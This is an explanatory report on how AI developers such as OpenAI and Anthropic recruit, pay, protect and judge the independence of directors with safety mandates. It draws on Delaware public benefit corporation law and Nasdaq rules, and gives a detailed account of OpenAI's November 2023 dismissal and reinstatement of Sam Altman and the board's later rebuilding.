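# Recruiting and retaining independent directors with safety mandates at AI developers

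## What independent directors do, and how they are chosen, paid and protected

An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no ties to it that are likely to bias their decisions. US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, so that the people supervising managers do not depend on those managers for a job. A few artificial intelligence (AI) developers also give some of their independent directors a safety mandate, which is a written duty or power to weigh the safety of AI systems, even if doing so reduces profit.

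OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives that mandate to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and appoints its directors. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can elect most of the company's board. These bodies are novel, but they work within ordinary corporate and charity law. How much their members can do depends on who can dismiss them, what managers tell them, which ties disqualify them and who pays if they are sued.

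### What a board decides and how it finds things out

A board sits between a company's owners and its managers. As Anthropic explains in its published account of the trust, the board chooses and supervises the company's leaders, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Boards also decide matters too large for managers to decide alone, such as selling the company, issuing new shares or setting executives' pay, and they delegate nearly everything else.

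No general rule of corporate law requires the board to approve the release of an AI model, so directors decide on a release only if they have reserved that decision to themselves or managers bring it to them. Anthropic gives the deployment of a particular system as an example of a decision in which its board may weigh harm to outsiders alongside stockholders' returns. The trust is there for extreme events, and Anthropic does not expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Its role is to ensure, for instance, that the company's leaders have reason to put careful checks of future models for catastrophic risks ahead of being first to market.

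A non-executive director, one who does not manage the company, learns about it mostly from the managers the board supervises, who write and present the papers for each meeting. Directors rely on managers a little less when an audit committee deals directly with the company's outside auditors, and when directors meet without executives in the room, as they commonly do. Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, also gives each director a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to the job, but this right is most useful to a director who already knows what to look for. The board will not hear of a bad safety test result if managers leave it out of the board papers and no director knows enough to ask for it.

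The accounting firm PwC polled about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), and 81% of those who answered the question thought their own boards could challenge management on strategy more effectively. PwC concluded that boards were still developing the skills and information flows they need to govern AI.

A company can also appoint a non-voting observer, who attends board meetings and sees board papers but can influence a decision only by persuading the directors who vote. OpenAI gives this position to the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

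### Whom directors answer to

In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Anthropic believes that all the key accountability mechanisms in corporate law therefore push directors towards stockholders' financial interests, even though the law may allow them to consider other interests.

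Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what a company's directors must consider, but leaves most of the rules on how they are chosen, paid and protected the same. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 365, its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This duty is hard to breach, because a director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could therefore meet the duty whether it gave safety a little weight or a great deal. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public's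 interest in the benefit.

Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough where that is less than 2%. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the October 2025 restructuring closed, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% holding about $10 billion, more than most investors could afford. Anthropic expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it lists, according to an October 2026 Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and at that price $2 million buys roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. Going public would therefore let an ordinary pension fund or a group of determined small shareholders sue, though they would still have to overcome the lenient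 standard that section 365 sets for directors. A person who was harmed by an AI system but owned no shares could not bring the claim.

OpenAI describes a PBC as a company that has to advance its stated mission. Anthropic says the form gives directors legal latitude to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, which is why it added a trust. The mandatory wording of section 365 supports OpenAI's description, but Anthropic's is closer to what a director would experience.

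A charity has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. Members of the public generally cannot sue them for neglecting it. The state attorney general enforces those duties, and can investigate a charity and ask a court to remove its directors or stop a misuse of its assets. OpenAI's restructuring followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring left the Foundation with sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, and power to replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, notes that the Foundation's right to dismiss those directors is not exclusive, and that its approval rights over safety and security include the power to halt a model's release. Attorneys general have no money at stake and far more legal power than a small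 shareholder, but they also have many other charities to watch.

As of June 2026, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The same person may therefore serve a charitable purpose on the Foundation's board and balance it against investors' returns on the Group's.

Directors of Delaware companies also have a duty of oversight, under a standard that the state's Court of Chancery set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks and breaches of law to the board's attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, which the courts treat as disloyalty, so a weak system or a missed warning is not enough for liability. The duty to balance is less strict on this point, because under Section 365 a director without a conflict of interest does not act disloyally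 by getting the balance wrong, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Directors who hear the evidence on a dangerous model and unwisely favour profit are therefore fairly safe in law, and safer than directors who never tried to find out whether the model was dangerous.

### Tests of independence

Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, whose rule 5605 contains fixed tests of a director's independence, which Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out. A director fails if the company has employed them within the past three years, or if a family member has been one of its executive officers in that time. A director also fails if they or a family member accepted more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period, not counting fees for board service. If a director passes these tests, the board, made up of the director's colleagues, must still consider the director's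 other relationships, judge whether they matter, and record a finding that the director is independent.

Under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares does not stop a director from counting as independent. Vnuk, White and Jean-Louis, in *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*, found that 91% of the 100 largest US public companies require outside directors to hold a minimum amount of stock, most often worth five times their yearly cash fee. Nasdaq's test is meant to ensure independence from management, and a director with shares has a reason to resist managers who waste the owners' money. Similarly, under section 365 of the PBC statute, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict in balancing profit against public benefit.

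A financial stake in the company is a source of bias for someone whose job is to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Anthropic therefore bars its trustees from holding equity in the company or sharing in its profits, and pays them only for their time and service. The ban does not cover the directors whom the trustees elect.

Delaware courts instead assess a director's independence separately for each decision. They consider whether the director is so beholden to someone with a stake in the outcome, through money, career or friendship, that the director would put that person's interests ahead of the company's. In a 2003 case, the Court of Chancery declined to accept two Stanford professors as independent investigators of insiders at the software company Oracle, because those insiders had close ties to Stanford, some of them as donors. Under a 2025 amendment to Delaware law, if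 a listed company's board has found a director independent under exchange rules, courts strongly presume that the director is disinterested in transactions to which the director is not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption.

Suppose that a listed developer wants to appoint Margaret Holt, an invented security engineer. Holt left the company four years ago, kept shares now worth $3 million, and runs a university laboratory to which the chief executive has personally given money. She passes Nasdaq's fixed tests, and the board may well find her independent. A ban on owning shares would rule her out. A Delaware court's view would depend on what the board was deciding. If it were choosing an auditor, Holt would probably count as independent. If it were deciding whether to investigate the chief executive for concealing a failed safety test, the gift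 to her laboratory could lead the court to find that she was not independent, and it would be prudent for her to step out of that decision. Selling her shares would satisfy the ban but would not resolve the conflict created by the gift. If she had instead left two years ago and sold all her shares then, she would satisfy the ban but fail Nasdaq's tests. None of these tests measures whether she knows anything about AI safety or would ever contradict a chief executive.

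### From search to renewal

A committee of the board usually runs the search for a new director, often with a recruitment firm. Anthropic's board spent a year searching and interviewing before it named the trust's first five trustees in 2023. Candidates for director then fill in a questionnaire about their jobs, relatives, payments and investments. Lawyers compare the answers with the stock exchange's rules, and the board decides whether each candidate is independent.

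Who then elects the nominees varies by company. Stockholders vote at an ordinary company, and the Foundation appoints directors at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the trust elects a majority, and the co-founders' special shares carry great weight in choosing the rest. Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors, in consultation with the company. Because the trust controls so many seats, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, where she will help search for the directors who supervise management.

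Most large US companies now elect every director annually. Anthropic's trustees also had one-year terms under the original design, although its board will move to staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have gone. Short terms make it easier for whoever controls renewal to drop a troublesome member, because not renewing someone takes less explanation than dismissing them. Most directors still stay for several terms. The NACD's *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026), from the US association of corporate directors, reports a median tenure of 6.1 years across 1,400 public companies, down from 8.7 in 2015.

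Those chosen this way are mostly experienced executives. The *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, covers boards in the main index of large US companies. It reports that 37% of new independent directors were current or former chief executives, up from 30% a year earlier, and another 27% came from finance. Their average age was 60. Spencer Stuart counted only 364 appointments across the index, fewer than one per board.

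PwC's survey of directors helps to explain the pattern. 81% rate a candidate's fit with the board's culture as very important, while only 27% say the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Yet 55% would like to replace at least one colleague, and 39% of those directors cite insufficient expertise, up from 21% in 2025. The preference for fit is a particular problem for safety mandates, because a director who holds one may have to disagree with the rest of the board.

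### What directors receive

Companies pay directors mainly through a retainer, which is a fixed yearly cash fee, and a yearly grant of company stock. The stock often comes as restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares after a period of service. Directors who chair committees usually get more, and some companies also pay ordinary committee members extra. Travel expenses are the only other common benefit.

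Surveys of large companies agree closely on how much they pay directors. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025) gives an average of $336,352 for pay reported in 2025. The table compares medians from Vnuk and colleagues, and from a Conference Board study in EIN Presswire's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, with the policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026. That policy takes effect just before the company lists. Its terms are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which took them from the prospectus of 26 October 2026.

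| Companies | Total per director | Cash | Stock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 largest US companies, 2026 filings | $342,000 | 35% | 65% | Vnuk and colleagues |
| S&P 500, 2025 filings | about $325,000 | $105,000 | $190,000 | EIN Presswire |
| Russell 3000 (a broad US index), 2025 filings | $257,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | EIN Presswire |
| Anthropic's policy | $425,000 | $100,000 | $325,000 | Financial Express |

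Anthropic's basic pay package for directors is about a quarter above the median for the 100 largest companies, and 76% of it is stock, compared with 65% at those companies. The cash portion is unremarkable. Anthropic pays committee chairs another $30,000, the same as the median for audit committee chairs at the 100 largest. Those companies pay a non-executive board chair a median of $200,000 extra.

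Directors approve their own pay. After a series of lawsuits over this practice, 79% of the 100 largest companies now have a ceiling on director pay that shareholders have voted on. The median ceiling is $800,000.

It is harder to tell how much time directors give in return for this pay, because companies report meetings and seldom hours. Vnuk and colleagues found a median of nine audit committee meetings a year, six for pay committees and five for nominating committees. A director on two of these committees would attend between 11 and 15 such meetings a year, plus those of the full board, and would have to read the papers for each. Companies whose boards met more than twice as often as the median paid only about 3% more. That small difference is tolerable at a manufacturer in a quiet year. But members of a safety committee must give much more time for about the same pay when their company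 releases several major models a year and perhaps has an incident to investigate in between.

### Indemnity and insurance

A single court judgment could exceed everything a director will earn from a board seat, so few people join a board without protection. A Delaware company may put a clause in its certificate of incorporation that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Indemnity is the company's promise to pay a director's legal costs and, in many cases, settlements and judgments. Delaware permits it where the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the action served the company. Directors' and officers' liability insurance reimburses the company for those payments. It can also pay the director directly, up to the policy limit, when the company is insolvent or legally barred from paying.

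Section 365 gives PBC directors further protection. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the damages clause and the indemnity still apply. A company could write a stricter rule into its certificate. The statutory protection makes it easier to recruit a director who expects to vote against a lucrative release, but it equally protects one who approves every release without much thought.

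### Why safety mandates are hard to fill

AI expertise is scarce on boards generally. In PwC's survey, 71% of directors named AI among the skills their boards most needed to strengthen. Only 43% of chief executives said their board had expertise matching the company's most pressing issues, compared with 63% of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025).

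An ordinary company whose board lacks AI expertise can recruit someone from the AI industry. This is harder for a developer of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, because few people understand these systems well enough to question its managers. Many of these experts work for, advise or hold shares in the developer or a rival, or regulate AI developers.

Paul Christiano's career shows how small this circle is. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He later evaluated frontier models for the US government at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had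 been off OpenAI's staff long enough to pass Nasdaq's three-year test if it had applied. His government post was the more immediate conflict. In that post he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government loses his expertise for much the same work that he will do as an OpenAI overseer.

The other option is to recruit from industries with long experience of dangerous products and close regulation. As of the October 2026 filing, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Candidates like these are more numerous and have fewer ties to rival developers, but they have to take more technical claims on trust from the managers whose judgment they are supposed to check.

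## OpenAI's nonprofit board up to November 2023

OpenAI's outside directors also had to trust much of what managers told them, and in November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer believed him. Altman returned within five days, and two of the three outside directors lost their seats. The directors had acted within their legal powers, but their difficulties began with how the board chose its members and its failure to replace those who left.

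### A board that chose itself

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity without shareholders, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its first bylaws are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's attorney general. Under those bylaws, only the directors could elect or remove directors. Each year they elected a board of one to seven people by majority vote. A majority could also remove a director at any time and without cause by signing a written consent, without a meeting or warning. No one outside the board had a vote that could break a deadlock.

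In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to work out who had served on the board. The table lists the directors who were neither founders nor staff.

| Outside director | Background | Joined | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 | His wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic |
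| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, venture capitalist | March 2018 | January 2023 | Investments in other AI companies |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | April 2018 | Stayed on | |
| Sue Yoon | Worked in venture capital, later on robotics at Google | September 2018 | November 2019 | None found |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | November 2023 | Altman's return |
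| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company | 2019 or 2020 | March 2023 | None found |
| Will Hurd | Former CIA officer and Republican congressman | May 2021 | July 2023 | Presidential campaign |
| Helen Toner | Director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | September 2021 | November 2023 | Altman's return |

Several of these directors already had ties to OpenAI. Karnofsky took his seat when Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit $30 million. Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and advised it since 2015, according to Malay Mail (2023), and Zilis had been an adviser. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board as Karnofsky was leaving. Loeber infers from this that he picked her as his successor.

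McCauley explained why she joined the board in a video deposition shown to jurors in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning their charitable mission. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she believed could resist pressure from investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That structure still depended on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

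When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a stake in that business at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In its announcement, OpenAI put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit for investors and employees (quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner, 2024). By November 2023 the independent directors held no equity, according to OpenAI (2023).

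The restriction did not cover other kinds of conflict. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it, which is the sort of commercial conflict any company would worry about. Loeber thinks he should have resigned when he started Poe. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Loeber objects that the two were likely to vote alike, and thinks Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic hints at a corporate conflict. This objection is harder to accept in full, because their interest in AI governance was also much of what qualified them to oversee a charity with a safety mission.

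### Three resignations and no replacements

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so the directors had presumably raised the original limit of seven. Six came from outside OpenAI, and the other three were Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. By mid-July three of the outside directors had left.

Hoffman announced in March that he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said Altman had been adamant that he go. If they were right, the chief executive had pushed out one of the people who supervised him, although Hoffman's conflict was real enough to justify the request.

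Zilis resigned the same month. RTÉ describes her as the mother of four of Musk's children, and Musk had begun to criticise OpenAI heavily in public. A reader's comment on Loeber's timeline links her departure to that criticism, but Loeber lists her reasons as unknown. Hurd left in July to run for president and ended his campaign in October. US charities may not take part in election campaigns, so he could hardly have stayed on the board while he ran.

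Three executives and three outsiders remained. WIRED pointed out that the board no longer had the independent majority that Altman had recently described to US senators.

After Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI added D'Angelo within about two months. But in 2023, the directors disagreed for months about whom to appoint, according to The New York Times. Electing a director required a majority, which was four votes on the six-member board. The executives and the outsiders each needed votes from the other group to fill a seat, and both had reason to care who got it, since one appointment could decide later votes.

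Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and the run of departures created that majority. Once Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, they had four of the six votes. All four were needed to remove Altman, because he and Brockman would have opposed it and three votes would not have been a majority.

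Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left in 2023 had stayed. The vote count does not quite support this, because the four votes of Sutskever and the outside directors would still have been a majority of seven. If two had stayed, dismissal would have required a fifth vote. But even one more outside director might have asked for better evidence or more time.

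### The case against Altman

Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. She said there was no single cause.

Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. In a 2024 podcast interview, she had also said that Altman concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The claim about safety processes is the most serious for a board with a safety mission.

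McCauley told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns", including dishonesty, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She blamed repeated crises on Altman's behaviour and described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Mira Murati, chief technology officer during that period, testified that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her.

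Murati was also the source of much of the written evidence. After the three independent directors heard Sutskever's concerns, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying consistently and setting executives against each other, and he recalled that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

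The secrecy made the evidence harder to check. In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition, Sutskever acknowledged that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to particular people, but he could not recall the directors discussing this. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was in matters like this.

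Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the same model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was asked to assume the facts, so his testimony helps to show what the board should have done if the accusation was true, but does little to show that it was true.

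Toner's own seat was insecure by then. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered it close to inappropriate for a director and talked to Altman about it. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board, which could remove a director with four votes, the same number it needed to remove the chief executive.

### The dismissal and Altman's return

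On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They had told him only minutes earlier, on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chairman and director. If the 2016 voting rules still applied, four signatures were enough to remove both men from the board without notice.

In its public statement, the board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. It gave no example. It also wrote that a majority of the board was independent. This was true of the four remaining directors, three of whom were outsiders, but outsiders had not been a majority the day before.

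The board named Murati interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that day. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A charity's directors can reasonably take that view, because their duty is to its purpose and not to the survival of a business it owns. Sutskever accepted the principle for extreme circumstances but did not think these were extreme enough.

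The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday, while Murati was working to bring Altman back, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of Twitch.

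The staff responded on Monday 20 November with a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) counted more than 700 signatures from about 750 employees, and a later count was 745 out of 770. Sutskever also signed, and Calcalist reported that he later testified he had changed sides because he feared for the company's survival.

The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman, Brockman and other staff jobs in a new AI operation. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a sale of OpenAI shares, to be led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what employees thought about Altman's honesty. Some probably signed out of loyalty to him and others to protect their shares, and Toner later said that many had feared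 retaliation if they did not support him.

The two sides reached a settlement on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, though at first neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, as Fortune (2023) reported when the reinstatement became official. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

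Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman came back (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). The outgoing directors got one concession, an investigation, which they had made a condition of their departure, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

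### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, so they were more detached than anyone else on the board. But they had joined under the settlement that restored Altman and would have to work with him afterwards. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

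WilmerHale concluded that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also concluded that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen the turmoil that followed. Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a limited defence of Altman, since a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The summary contains no finding on whether he had misled the directors, which was the question that mattered most to them.

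WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and also found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The former directors also cited a loss of trust, but they connected it to safety. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes. McCauley increasingly doubted that the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. A board that cannot rely on the person who reports to it may be unable to oversee safety, even if it has no objection to any particular product.

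Toner and McCauley responded on the day the summary was released. They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. Two months later, they argued in The Economist that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

OpenAI published no full report. Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom, which filled hundreds of published pages. Outsiders learned more in April 2026, when The New Yorker described the memos by Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The trial added sworn testimony a few weeks later but did not decide who was right about the dismissal. An advisory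 jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

### Why the dismissal did not last

Defenders of the board think these events show that its independence worked. Three outsiders with no shares in OpenAI dismissed a celebrated chief executive while the company was growing fast and employees were about to sell shares. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. On this view, the directors used their judgment as they were meant to, and failed because they had too little information and almost no support among the staff.

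Critics blame the directors themselves for the failure. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of the alleged lack of candour. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Even Hoffman, who had sat on the board until the start of the year, still did not know why it had fired Altman, according to International Business Times UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure Why The Board Fired*. After Altman's return, a senior employee told Semafor that staff were "still in the dark about a lot of things".

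The directors kept their plans secret before the dismissal because they feared that Altman would organise against them, and he did so within hours of finding out. That does not explain why they said so little afterwards. Giving examples of the conduct that concerned them might have exposed Murati and others who had provided evidence, and perhaps invited a lawsuit. But employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them did not, and the directors gave them almost no information on which to base that choice.

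The vacancies help explain why the board dismissed Altman more than why the dismissal was reversed. A full board might have handled it more carefully, or might never have voted for it. But once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the non-employee directors kept legal control of it, with three of the four remaining seats even after Sutskever changed sides. Since October 2025, removing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). That rule would not have changed the result in 2023, because all three non-employee directors were in favour of the dismissal.

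Poor information did more damage. For years the directors had relied largely on Altman for their knowledge of the company. When they began to doubt him, they turned to Sutskever and Murati, both of whom supported his return within days of his firing. Regular contact with other managers and safety staff would have let the directors test the accusations and prepare a case they could defend in public. It might also have warned them how employees would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

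Even with better information, the directors would have had little control over the people and computers that OpenAI needed. Fortune (2023) quoted a colleague's report that described the company as entirely dependent on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. Neither investors nor employees could vote the directors out, but both could take what they supplied elsewhere. The directors could lawfully have refused to resign and let the staff leave. They would then have controlled a company with few researchers, while most of its former employees built AI systems at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority.

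## How OpenAI rebuilt its board after November 2023

The settlement that brought Altman back left OpenAI's nonprofit with three directors, all from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. By the end of September 2026 the board had grown to eleven, and Altman was its only executive. OpenAI had also begun paying its outside directors, who had previously been unpaid. Most of the directors it recruited had run large organisations or worked in finance. It also appointed two AI safety specialists, but neither has a vote on the board of OpenAI Group, which runs the business.

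### Who joined and who left

The first new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, joined in March 2024, as OpenAI published the findings of the WilmerHale review. OpenAI (2024) said that they had experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. None of them had a background in AI safety. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, and specialists in cybersecurity and AI safety joined that summer. The table lists everyone who has served since the settlement. The joining dates for Paul Nakasone and Adebayo Ogunlesi come from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

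| Director | Joined | Background | Experience OpenAI wanted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Kept his seat in the settlement | |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, runs the AI company Sierra | Joined in the settlement | |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 | Economist, former US Treasury secretary | Joined in the settlement | November 2025, after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein |
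| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Physician, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Global leadership, regulation | |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Global leadership, regulation | |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | Chief executive of Instacart, former head of the Facebook app | Global leadership, regulation | 2025, to become an OpenAI executive |
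| Sam Altman | March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned to his old seat | |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Cybersecurity | |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | AI safety | |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Finance and infrastructure | |
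| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Global leadership, technological change | |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY, a US bank | Global leadership, technological change | |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher and government adviser | AI safety | |

The new board chose its own members, as the old one had. The nonprofit's members elect its directors, and the directors are its only members, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. No shareholder, donor or regulator had a vote on these appointments.

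Simo's departure shows a gap in the usual tests of independence. OpenAI reported that eight of its nine directors were independent at the end of 2024, which must have included her. In May 2025 it announced that she would become chief executive of its applications business and report to Altman. Nasdaq's three-year test covers only past employment, so it misses a director who is about to join the staff. A director who hopes for a senior job has a reason to please the chief executive who could offer it. Nothing public suggests that this affected Simo's votes. A company could remove the temptation by barring directors from executive jobs for a year or two after they leave the board, though it would lose some good executives.

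Summers resigned from the board and gave up his other public roles in November 2025, a few days after a congressional committee released his emails with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. OpenAI appointed no new directors for the next eight months. Three departures in 2023 had left the board evenly split between executives and outsiders, but this time the delay did much less harm because the board still had seven outsiders and only one executive.

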